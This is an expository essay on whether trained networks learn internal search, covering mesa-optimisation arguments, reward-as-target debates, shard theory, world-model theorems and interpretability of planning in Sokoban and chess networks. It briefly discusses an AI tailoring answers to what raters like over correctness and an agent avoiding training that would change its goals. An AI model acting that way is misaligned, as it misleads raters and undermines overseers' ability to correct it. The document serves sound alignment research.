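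This argument needs a reason why training would favour short descriptions, because gradient descent doesn't measure their length. The usual reason is that simple behaviours take up more of the space of possible weights. For example, if a network has 1,000 weights that can each take two values, 2⁹⁰⁰ settings produce a behaviour that fixes 100 of the weights, but only 2⁷⁰⁰ produce one that fixes 300. Training that starts from random weights is much more likely to reach the first behaviour. Many researchers give the same explanation for why networks with more weights than training examples still do well on new data.

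Defenders of the compression argument expect a network to plan as a chess player does, using shortcuts instead of listing complete plans and scoring them one by one. One shortcut is to ignore some constraints temporarily. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the straight-line distance to the exit suggests which passage to try first. This shortcut works wherever the exit is, so a network could learn it once for an environment and use it for many goals. A long route can also be split into shorter ones, so a single procedure can solve both the whole problem and its parts. On this view, varied training should produce a *retargetable* procedure, which takes in a goal and returns a plan for it.

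Critics find this notion of search too broad, because a lookup table with an entry for each goal also takes in a goal and returns a plan. Some exact algebraic methods would count too, although they compute the best answer directly without considering others. A retargetable procedure meets the conditions for internal search only if it also predicts outcomes and compares them. The compression argument makes it likely that networks reuse computations across goals, but it doesn't show that they predict and compare outcomes.

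### The cost of searching inside a network

Short programs can take a very long time to run. One of the shortest programs for sorting a pack of cards shuffles it until it happens to be in order. With only ten cards, this takes more than 3.6 million shuffles on average. Human programmers often choose short programs anyway, because their time costs more than the computer's.

Networks face different limits, because developers fix the number of weights and the amount of computation before training starts. One critic of the compression argument imagines a budget of at most 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A network that uses part of this budget to examine bad candidates has less left for a better policy. But it gains nothing directly by leaving some of its weights idle. Search shortens the policy's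 description, but gradient descent favours short descriptions only weakly, and search uses up scarce computation.

The comparison with humans also becomes less convincing. Evolution selects DNA, which determines the brain's structure only indirectly, so evolution favours compact descriptions of that structure. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls this an "information funnel" and acknowledges that deep learning lacks one, because gradient descent sets each weight directly.

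"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) concedes much of the case against expecting training to produce search. According to the paper, a penalty on running time would probably favour heuristics worked out in advance. Developers of many current systems also use vastly more computation to train a model than to run it, which favours doing the optimisation during training. The paper adds that gradient descent has to reach a search procedure through small changes, most of which must improve the score. Half of a search procedure may not improve it, because a network that generates candidate plans but can't evaluate them may do no better than one that generates none.

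More plausibly, training would first produce good heuristics and then add a little search where they are unreliable. The resulting system would combine the two, and much of the dispute would then be about how much of each it uses. AlphaZero evaluates tens of thousands of positions before a move, while AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft at an expert level, probably doesn't evaluate many options before it acts. AlphaZero's network on its own is harder to classify. It was trained to imitate the results of a search, and it could do this by searching or by recognising positions in which a certain move tends to be best.

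The computation argument is strongest for a network that must answer in a single pass. Hubinger and colleagues predicted that memory would make search more likely, because a *recurrent* network, which passes some of its activations to its next step, has more time to finish a calculation. A language model that writes out its working before it answers also gains extra sequential steps. Neither argument is precise enough to settle what a particular network does, and *Searching for Search* says that researchers have very little idea which algorithms to expect.

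### How a reward changes a network

A network that searches must have some standard for scoring outcomes. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) disputes the assumption that reinforcement learning makes reward that standard. His argument concerns *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly to raise its expected reward.

For a network with weights θ that chooses an action a once, the expected reward is

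$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, R(a)$$

*Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL* uses an objective of this form to turn ordinary minimisation problems into reinforcement learning, for instance by setting the reward to minus the loss. The gradient of J is the average of R(a) times the gradient of log π(a). Training can estimate that average by letting the network act and using the action it took:

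$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

The change in the weights is proportional to the reward times the gradient of the log-probability of the action. A positive reward makes the action more likely in future, and a larger reward changes the weights more.

A network with a single weight θ might go right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise go left. θ starts at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for going right and −0.5 for going left. If the network goes right and receives a reward of 2, with a step size η of 1, then θ rises by 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the probability of going right rises to about 73%. A reward of 1 would have raised θ by only 0.5 and the probability to about 62%.

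After the update, the network contains the weight θ = 1 and no record of the reward. A reward of 20 with a step size of 0.1 would have produced the same weight. So would a reward of −2 for going left, because 1 × (−2) × (−0.5) is also 1. If the designers start to reward going left, the network will still go right 73% of the time until further training changes the weight.

Training still pushes behaviour towards higher reward. If going right always earns 2 and going left always earns 1, the average first update is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 in favour of going right, and with enough repetition the network will go right almost every time. So we can describe training as maximising reward, even though the network contains only a habit of going right. This is why Turner objects to treating reward as a kind of utility function.

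### Whether trained agents pursue reward

A larger network could represent reward and aim for it. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can't have both. In one of his examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts litter in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do this, such as a heuristic for grabbing litter near the centre of its view. The robot may later learn that the button causes reward, but it has never been rewarded for acting on that knowledge. If its goal is to clear litter, it may even avoid pressing the button, since that would train it to press buttons instead.

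Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as much as it selects for getting reward. In Hubinger's small mazes, for example, a green arrow marks the end, so training favours reaching the arrow as much as reaching the end. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but they rely on thorough exploration, and a real agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

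Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He expects that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions because they will lead to reward will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will favour it. His argument requires that the action that gets the most reward sometimes differs from the one that best completes the task, which is nearly always the case during training. If people rate an AI's answers, for example, the AI can usually get slightly higher ratings by working out what the particular rater will like than by aiming for a correct answer. Steve Byrnes replied that an agent that already cares about its task might deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it wants. To do so, it would have to understand its own training and be able to influence what it explores.

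I think Christiano's point limits Turner's conclusion more than it refutes his account of the update.

Turner's argument shows that trained systems don't automatically pursue reward, but this pursuit could still be likely when raters make predictable mistakes. Turner allows that training on a broad set of tasks could favour thoughts about reward, because these would help with both mazes and sonnets, while a heuristic for mazes helps only with mazes. His essay also left open what happens when developers start with a language model. In 2025 he conceded that such a model may already have thoughts about reward from its training on human text, and that later training may reinforce them.

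The update rule also does not determine what kind of algorithm training produces. Suppose one of two levers pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates occasionally swap. A simple network without memory learns to pull whichever lever has paid better, and after a swap it needs many more weight updates to switch levers. But a policy-gradient method can also train a recurrent network that receives its past rewards as an input. After training on many swaps, this network can adapt to a new swap without further weight updates.

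The best way to adapt is to estimate whether a swap has happened. If the chance of a swap starts at 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. Each pull without a payout is four times as likely if the levers have swapped, so three failures in a row bring the odds to 64 to 99, and a fourth brings them to 256 to 99, or about 72%. At that point the other lever offers more expected reward. A method with no model of its environment can thus produce a network that has one and uses it to maximise reward. The example doesn't show that this usually happens, because a network with the rule "switch after four failures in a row" would behave the same way here.

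### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope developed a broader account of what training produces, which they call *shard theory*. A *shard* is an influence on decisions that past reward has strengthened and that certain situations activate. A cleaning robot might have separate shards for picking up litter, keeping clear of people, and returning to its charger when the battery is low. A shard can be a simple reflex, or it can use a plan or a prediction.

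One simple way to write this is to give each action a a score in situation s:

$$\text{score}(a \mid s) = \sum_i w_i(s)\, v_i(a)$$

where v_i(a) is how strongly shard i favours the action and w_i(s) is how active that shard is in the situation. If the weights w_i are the same in every situation and each v_i measures the expected value of an action's outcomes, the agent is an expected utility maximiser. Shard theory holds that training usually leaves the weights dependent on context.

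This is also the core of Turner's objection to the picture of a network that searches with one fixed objective. In the discussion of *Reward is not the optimization target*, he says he expects policies in the early and middle stages of training to consist of heuristics that particular contexts activate, some of them sophisticated, instead of one line of reasoning about a sharply defined objective that runs everywhere. Reward arrives in particular situations and strengthens what was active in them, so no step of training requires the agent to weigh everything on one scale. (Turner also objects to designing agents that optimise a grader's score, which is a question about research strategy.)

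Proponents of shard theory concede that an agent with many shards may settle into something like a utility maximiser once it reflects on them. Suppose the cleaning robot will spend up to ten minutes on a can in a kitchen but only two minutes on a can in a corridor. It would then spend eight minutes fetching a kitchen can but pass two corridor cans that would take three minutes each. If it cares equally about cans in both places, it could collect more in less time by using the same limit everywhere, and noticing this would give it a reason to do so. It would have no such reason if it cared more about clean kitchens than clean corridors.

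Even after the concession, the two views still differ on what happens before an agent can reflect and on what it ends up wanting. An agent whose shards reach a compromise could still care about people and kitchens, which an agent with a single objective learned from reward would not. The concession also covers only the agent's preferences, not whether the agent acts on them by searching.

### Capable agents must know how their environment works

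All sides can agree on one thing that training requires. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment behaves. By a *world model* they mean a transition model, that is, an approximation of the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Their theorem assumes that:

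- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other;
- the agent sees the complete state and has a deterministic policy;
- the agent receives a goal, which is a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences;
- for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

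Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the policy with different goals can work out estimates P̂ of the transition probabilities, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a transition has a true probability of 50%, and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.1) on sequences of 101 sub-goals, the estimate will be within about 7.5 percentage points of the true value. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, sequences of 901 sub-goals give the same bound. Even an unreliable agent must therefore encode accurate information about its environment if it keeps some fraction of the best success rate over very long tasks.

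The proof works by offering the agent choices between two goals. Suppose pressing a switch opens a door with 70% probability. An experimenter asks the agent either to step left and then have the door open at most k times in ten presses, or to step right and then have it open more than k times. When k = 6, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so the best agent steps right. When k = 7, the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so the best agent steps left. Because the agent changes direction between k = 6 and k = 7, the experimenter can tell that the door opens about seven times in ten, without looking inside the agent.

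Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover them. The estimates were still accurate on average, and the error shrank with the length of the tasks an agent could handle, at roughly the rate in the theorem. This suggests that the result doesn't require an agent to be equally competent at every goal, though the environment was tiny. By contrast, the researchers prove that when agents only pursue goals they can reach with their next action, even an optimal agent's choices place no useful limits on the probabilities.

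An agent can have a world model without using it to search. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem applies to any architecture, including a giant lookup table that lists the right action for every goal and history. An experimenter could recover the transition probabilities from the table's answers. In terms of the six conditions, the theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to predict outcomes, but not that the agent makes those predictions when it acts or uses them to compare candidate plans.

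An agent can satisfy the theorem without planning a route to anything, as a proof in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows. The paper extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe, provided δ is below one half. (The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two goals always does at least half as well as the best one, and its choices reveal nothing.) In the proof, an optimal agent makes a single informed choice at the start and then moves at random until it has met all its sub-goals. This works because the goals have no deadline, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

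The theorem still gives some reason to expect search. A network that handles long and varied tasks already has the knowledge a planner would need, so training would only have to add a way to generate plans and compare them. But the computation argument is about how much computation those additions would take.

### Predictions that would separate the two sides

Because capable agents of either kind need a world model, finding one inside a network doesn't tell us whether it searches. The two sides make different predictions about other experiments:

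| Experiment | If training produced search | If training produced heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Give the trained network more steps before it acts | It solves hard new problems that it failed before | Its choices change little |
| Block the plan it was about to follow | It switches to another plan it had represented and scored | It repeats its usual response or reacts to the obstacle when it gets there |
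| Replace the goal it represents internally | It makes suitable plans for the new goal in many situations | Its behaviour changes only in some contexts |
| Train similar networks on more varied tasks | Later networks compare plans more | Later networks have broader rules |

None of these experiments is decisive alone. Extra steps could help a network refine a single plan without comparing it with others, and a broad enough set of heuristics could handle a replaced goal. Shard theory predicts several goal representations whose influence depends on the situation, so if it is right, researchers should be able to remove one and leave the rest working. They can test whether an agent pursues reward by offering it a choice between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without reward, provided it understands the difference.

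The 2019 arguments also suggest looking first at recurrent networks trained on tasks where each new problem needs its own plan and a wrong move can be impossible to undo. Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, is one such task, and several groups of researchers have looked for plans inside networks that learned to play it.

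## Sokoban networks that learned to plan

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes around a grid until every box stands on a target. It moves up, down, left or right, and if it walks into a box, it pushes the box one square ahead unless something is in the way. It can't pull, so a bad push can make a level impossible to solve. Here is a small level, with @ for the agent, $ for a box, T for a target and # for a wall:

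```
     1  2  3  4  5  6
A    #  #  #  #  #  #
B    #  @  .  .  .  #
C    #  .  $  .  .  #
D    #  .  .  #  .  #
E    #  .  .  #  T  #
F    #  #  #  #  #  #
```

If the agent pushes the box down twice, the box ends up at E3, with a wall below it and another to its right. To push it out, the agent would have to stand inside one of those walls, so the level is lost. The solution is to push the box right twice and then down twice. Between the right and down pushes, the agent has to walk round to the square above the box, so it needs seven moves in total.

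The levels in the research are larger, with an 8×8 playing area, four boxes and four targets, and the route of one box can block another. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward, pushing a box onto a target adds 1, pushing it off again subtracts 1, and solving the level adds 10. The seven-move solution above would earn 11 − 0.7 = 10.3. An agent that pushes the easiest box first to earn a quick point may miss the 10 points for solving the level.

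### A network without a built-in planner

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a type of recurrent network called a DRC ("deep repeated ConvLSTM") on Sokoban. Most later work examines the DRC(3,3) version, which has three recurrent layers and runs all three three times before each move. Each run through the layers is a *tick*. The network therefore does nine layers of computation in sequence per move, and it carries its memory over to the next move.

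This memory has the same shape as the board. Each layer keeps 32 grids of numbers, called *channels*, so the three layers together hold 96 numbers for every square. A layer updates the numbers for a square from those in the 3×3 patch around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The network has about 1.29 million weights.

Training was *model-free*, meaning that nobody gave the network the rules of Sokoban or trained it to predict the next position. It learned from reward, through the kind of policy-gradient method described in the previous section. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the test levels. A network designed to simulate future positions solved 84%, and one designed to imitate a standard planning algorithm solved 56%.

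Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They asked whether a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly should be denied the label only because of how it works inside. As signs of planning, they looked for an agent that could cope with new levels, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to think. When they gave the agent extra time by repeating the opening position before letting it move, it solved considerably more levels.

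In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) retrained the network and published it. Six thinking steps raised their copy's solve rate on medium-difficulty levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. Part of the reason is that the network is greedy without time to think. On levels it solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them.

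We would expect this result if training had produced search, but it has other explanations. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a 2024 post from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, presented the retrained network as a mesa-optimiser that others could study. A reader asked whether the network used the extra time to look ahead or only to extract more complicated features from the current position, as a deeper network without memory would. We can't tell from the solve rate which it did.

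### Walking in circles

The retrained network also often walked in a circle and returned to its starting point without touching a box, mostly within the first five steps of a level. Each of these steps lowers the score by 0.1 points, so training should have removed the habit unless it brought some benefit.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues argue that circling benefits the network by giving it extra computation. When they gave the network six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also replaced circles in the middle of play with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the path it had originally taken after circling for 30 steps or more.

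In a further experiment, they trained new networks with a "do nothing" action. The smaller they made the penalty for this action relative to that for a move, the more often the networks used it, while the total number of steps spent circling or standing still stayed about the same. Some circles are probably accidents, but most seem to be a way of delaying a move the agent could not undo. Six wasted steps lose the agent only 0.6 points, compared with the 10 points it gets for solving the level.

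### Reading the plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and used probes to look for a plan inside it. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, or "never" if it would not. In the small level above, the correct answers are "right" at C3 and C4, "down" at C5 and D5, and "never" everywhere else. A second probe did the same for the agent's own path.

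The probes did much better than probes trained on the raw board. Each read only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square, so it could hardly have worked out a route by itself. The researchers drew the probes' answers on the board as arrows, which mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Chains of arrows grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In some levels the network first formed a short route, then replaced it with a longer one because the short one was blocked.

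The plans also improved with time. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate over those ticks. In the retrained network, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

To test whether the plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which a box could reach its target by a short route or a long one. The agent normally chose the short route. They added the probe's "never" pattern to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. With edits to the third layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 80.6% of the time, against 4.1% for random patterns of similar size. The equivalent test for the agent's own path succeeded 98.8%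 of the time, against 27.8% for random patterns. The arrows for the rest of the route usually changed too, so the network had built a new plan around the edit.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tried to redirect boxes in ordinary hard levels, where a sudden change of direction is often disastrous. Only 49.3% of their edits worked. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an attempt as successful if any of the three other directions worked without getting the box stuck against a wall. After they stopped editing, the network usually replaced a poor plan they had imposed with a better one.

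These results show that the network represents a plan and acts on it, but not that it compares plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They did not find two plans for the same box represented at once, or a number that gave the value of a plan. The time the network needed for a level was also mostly unrelated to how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine.

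### Path channels

A year later, several of the same researchers changed their minds. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels individually and found they could read the plan without a probe. In 59 channels, which they call *path channels*, high or low activation marks a future move. A "box right" channel, for example, marks the squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. Of these path channels, 20 track boxes, ten track the agent and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight hold the next move, eight mark targets, boxes or the agent, and 21 have no clear meaning.

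Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves ten to fifty steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second push, which moves to the short-term channel once the first push is done.

The researchers then tested whether the network depends on this memory. At every step, they erased what a set of channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing only 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the gap.

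They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action, on 10,000 recorded moves:

| What the researchers edited | Edits that produced the intended action |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
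| Probe for box directions (2024) | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent directions (2024) | 20.7% |

The first two rows provide little evidence about planning, since their channels come just before the output. The box path channels do only slightly better than the probe. The channels for the agent's own path improve on it more, but their score is still modest because they matter only while the agent is walking without a box, and the test also included moves where it pushes one.

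### How the network builds and selects a plan

Since each path channel has a known meaning, the weights that connect the channels have one too. A *kernel* is the small grid of weights that a layer uses to combine the activations around a square. In a much simplified form, the network updates the "push right" activation r at a square x as follows:

$$r_x \leftarrow f\big(\alpha\, r_{\text{left}} + \beta\, r_{\text{right}} + \gamma\, d_{\text{above}} + e_x - \delta\, d_x\big)$$

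Here r_left and r_right are the "push right" activations on the neighbouring squares, d is the "push down" activation, e_x is the input from the board, and f keeps the result within bounds. The first term extends a plan forwards, because a box pushed right from the square on the left lands on x, where the agent can push it right again. The second term extends a plan backwards, because a box that will be pushed right from the next square may have to come from x. The third allows a turn. The weight γ is smaller than α, so plans continue straight where they can. The last term makes the two directions compete for the same square, and similar terms connect the other directions.

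The extension kernels therefore encode where a push takes a box. This is part of a transition model, although nobody trained the network to predict anything about the board. In an idealised run on the small level, the plan develops like this:

1. The board input starts the chains. It activates "right" and "down" at the box on C3, and "down" at D5, because a box pushed down from there lands on the target.
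2. The kernels extend them. From the box, "right" spreads to C4 and "down" spreads to D3. From the target, "down" spreads back to C5, and a turn then adds "right" at C4, where the two chains meet.
3. The other chain from the box fails. It reaches E3, where the walls contribute negative activation. The same kernels that extended the chain now carry the negative values back along it, to D3 and then C3.
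4. At C3, "right" and "down" inhibit each other. "Right" is now stronger, so it suppresses "down".

The box channels then hold this plan:

```
     1  2  3  4  5  6
B    #  .  .  .  .  #
C    #  .  →  →  ↓  #
D    #  .  .  #  ↓  #
E    #  .  .  #  T  #
```

The agent's channels copy the route, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. They also fill in the walks from B2 to C2 and, later, round to B5. The next-move channels then select the entry at the agent's current square, which is "down".

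Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues tested the pruning in a 20×20 level where a chain from the target runs into a wall. Normally the negative activation travels back to the last junction and another route replaces the blocked one. When they made the activations at the wall positive, the network drew its plan straight through the wall. They repeated the edit in cases from 512 levels where a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative square. It stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to competition between directions, which also produces negative values in short-term channels.

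To study how plans compete, the researchers made a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Both were active at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had shut the other off. When the researchers deleted the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. This shows that the network holds two plans for one box at the same time and has a mechanism that keeps one of them, which the 2024 study lacked the evidence to show.

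The account also led to a successful repair. The retrained network had failed on large levels, and the path channels showed that its plans faded with distance. If each square passed on 90% of the activation it received, for example, a chain would keep 35% of its strength after ten squares but only 1.5% after forty. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by a constant, and the network, which had trained only on 10×10 boards, solved a 40×40 level. Their main text gives the constant as 1.4. Their appendix gives it as 1.2, and shows that with 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop and can no longer backtrack. (For boards of this size they also had to replace the network's output layer, which accepts only one size of input.)

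Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, also had path channels and extension kernels, and most had the competition between directions. An automatic method labelled the channels in these networks, and its labels matched the hand-made ones on the original network only moderately well. Still, the similarity across networks makes it unlikely that the mechanism was an accident of one training run. In the original network, the competition appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

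### Is it a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues claim to have answered the question of whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist. They use "agentic" to distinguish their case from earlier work, which had argued that some transformers perform a kind of regression internally and so optimise a mathematical loss without acting in an environment. They hold that a search algorithm needs a representation of states, a transition model, a rule for what to explore next and a value function that selects a plan, and that the Sokoban network has parts corresponding to all four.

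The value function is the weakest part of the case. A value function estimates future reward, so it should give a route of 13 pushes a lower value than a route of seven. The path channels do not encode this difference. The network usually takes the shorter route, but only because chains grow at about the same speed, so the shorter one connects first and then suppresses the other.

The researchers confirmed this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When both routes were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one. When the long route had three squares left to fill in and the short route had two, it chose the short one. The network chooses the route it completes first, which in ordinary play is usually the shorter one.

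The network estimates future reward because the training method requires it, but this estimate is a separate output and does not feed back into the plan. The network probably obtains it by counting the active squares in the path channels.

The network may still be searching, because a search doesn't have to score routes. Breadth-first search, a standard search algorithm, examines every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on. The first route to reach the goal is the shortest, so the algorithm needs only a test for whether a route has reached the goal. The Sokoban network has something close to this test, since targets contribute positive activation and walls negative.

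The 2019 definition also requires an explicit objective that scores the options. If "reaches a target without hitting a wall" counts as an objective and activation strength counts as a score, the network is an unusually well documented mesa-optimiser. On a stricter reading it does not qualify, because nobody has found a quantity in it that ranks complete solutions of a level. The broader reading seems reasonable to me for a route-finder, but it gives no reason to think, as the word "mesa-optimiser" might suggest, that the network weighs different kinds of outcome against each other like a utility maximiser.

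The same goes for the claim that the network's objective differs from the training reward. The two do differ, because the path channels leave out the penalty for each step. But Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the difference benign, and they had to write a plan into the network's memory by hand to reveal it.

Against the six conditions for internal search, the network does as follows:

| Condition | Met? | Evidence |
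|---|---|---|
| Candidate plans | Yes | Two routes for one box are active at the same time |
| Predicted outcomes | Partly | The kernels encode where each push takes a box and walls stop impossible pushes, but no one has found a prediction of the whole future board |
| An evaluation | Partly | Activation reflects whether a route connects or hits an obstacle, but not what it costs |
| Selection by score | Mostly | The stronger direction suppresses the weaker, though built-in biases settle ties |
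| A selection that decides the action | Yes | Edits to the box path channels change the action 86.3% of the time |
| One evaluation that holds across situations | Partly | The same weights apply on every square and work on larger boards, but some choices depend on irrelevant details |

### How far the result extends

This kind of planning is easy for the DRC to learn and easy for researchers to find, because the network's memory is laid out like the board, it applies the same weights at every square, and a push in Sokoban affects only neighbouring squares. The network can therefore plan a route by passing activation from square to square. A language model has no such layout for most of its tasks.

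Evidence from other networks is thinner. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found a similar plan in a network without memory. That network has to compute the plan from scratch at every move, mostly in its early and middle layers. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in another memoryless network, and in a DRC agent that plays a simple version of Pac-Man. The 2025 study traces how DRC(3,3) builds its plans, but none of this work does the same for the other networks.

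Even for DRC(3,3), the account is incomplete. It doesn't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does to save walking. Moving an obstacle slightly, or the agent by one square, can change which plan the agent chooses for no apparent reason. The agent's clearest failure is in coordinating the boxes. In one level, it endlessly tries to push two boxes onto the same target. Each route leads to a target, and the known mechanism checks only that, but the two routes together can't solve the level.

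## Chess and maze networks whose plans can be overridden

The Sokoban network plans from one square to the next, which would not work well in chess, where a bishop can act across the whole board and a good move depends on how the opponent will reply. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, contains a network that plays strongly even without a search algorithm. Researchers looking for plans inside this network too have found thousands of positions in which it ranks the winning move first partway through the computation but ranks another move first by the end.

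### One pass through the network

The full engine combines Monte Carlo tree search with a transformer that has two main outputs. The *policy head* gives a probability for each legal move, and the *value head* gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. To study the network by itself, researchers switch off the tree search and play the move with the highest probability. The network then produces each move in a single pass through its 15 layers, without being shown the board that would follow any candidate move.

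Training still relies on tree search. In the self-play games that supply the training data, the search repeatedly follows the moves with the highest value of

$$q_m + c\,p_m\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{1+n_m}$$

Here q_m is the average value the search has found so far after move m, p_m is the policy head's probability for that move, n_m is the number of visits to it, T is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c controls how much the search explores. Moves whose average value stays high collect the most visits. The policy head then learns to predict each move's share of the visits, so if 600 of 800 visits go to one knight move, the training target for that move is 75%.

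Strong play is therefore weak evidence of search inside the network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network reaches a Lichess rating above 2600 without tree search. But the network may have learned its moves from a tree search that looked ahead during training, much as a planner could fill in a lookup table for a maze. A network could learn to recognise the shape of a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, and play it on sight. A large collection of such patterns might produce strong play without look-ahead.

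### Three tests for the third move

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which simple patterns would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation for both sides. They kept the puzzles, about 22,500 in all, that were at least three moves long and that the main network solved but a smaller, weaker Leela network did not. They count each player's turn as one move, so the "third move" is the starting player's second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

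If the network looks ahead in this puzzle, it should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test squares individually. They made small changes to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept those that strongly affected the main network's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed position into a run on the original position, one square and one layer at a time.

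They measured the effect in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a move with probability p. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the altered one and the squares where the first and third moves land averaged only 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%.

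In their second test, the researchers stopped one attention head from moving information between two particular squares. An attention head assigns a number to each of the 4,096 pairs of squares, and that number controls how much information moves from one square to the other. One head in layer 12 often moved information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. When the researchers set the number for that pair to zero, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

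They also found attention heads that link squares according to how a knight, a bishop or a rook moves. In puzzles longer than three moves, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the square where the third move lands. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, which suggests that the network works out some of what the piece would do after reaching that square.

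In the third test, a probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

Together, these tests show that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They do not show that it compares plans, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle. The opponent's move also matters surprisingly little in the patching results. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles, but a full search in chess would have to check that a plan works against the opponent's best reply.

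### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Probes became less accurate the further ahead they predicted. For the seventh move their accuracy was low, though still better than on a random network. The head in layer 12 carried information back from the fifth move as well as the third. It responded most when the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, and did so at several points in the line. Cruz takes this to suggest that the network reuses one mechanism at different depths instead of learning a separate rule for each.

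The mechanism depends heavily on the position. When the first three moves all land on different squares, patching any single head has little effect. The layer 12 head matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in other lines.

Cruz also looked for alternative lines in 609 puzzles with two good first moves to which the network gave roughly equal probabilities. As expected, overwriting the activations at the square where one first move lands raised the odds of the other. Overwriting the activations at the square of one line's *third* move also often raised the odds of the other line's *first* move. We would expect this if the network represented both continuations and each one added support to its own first move.

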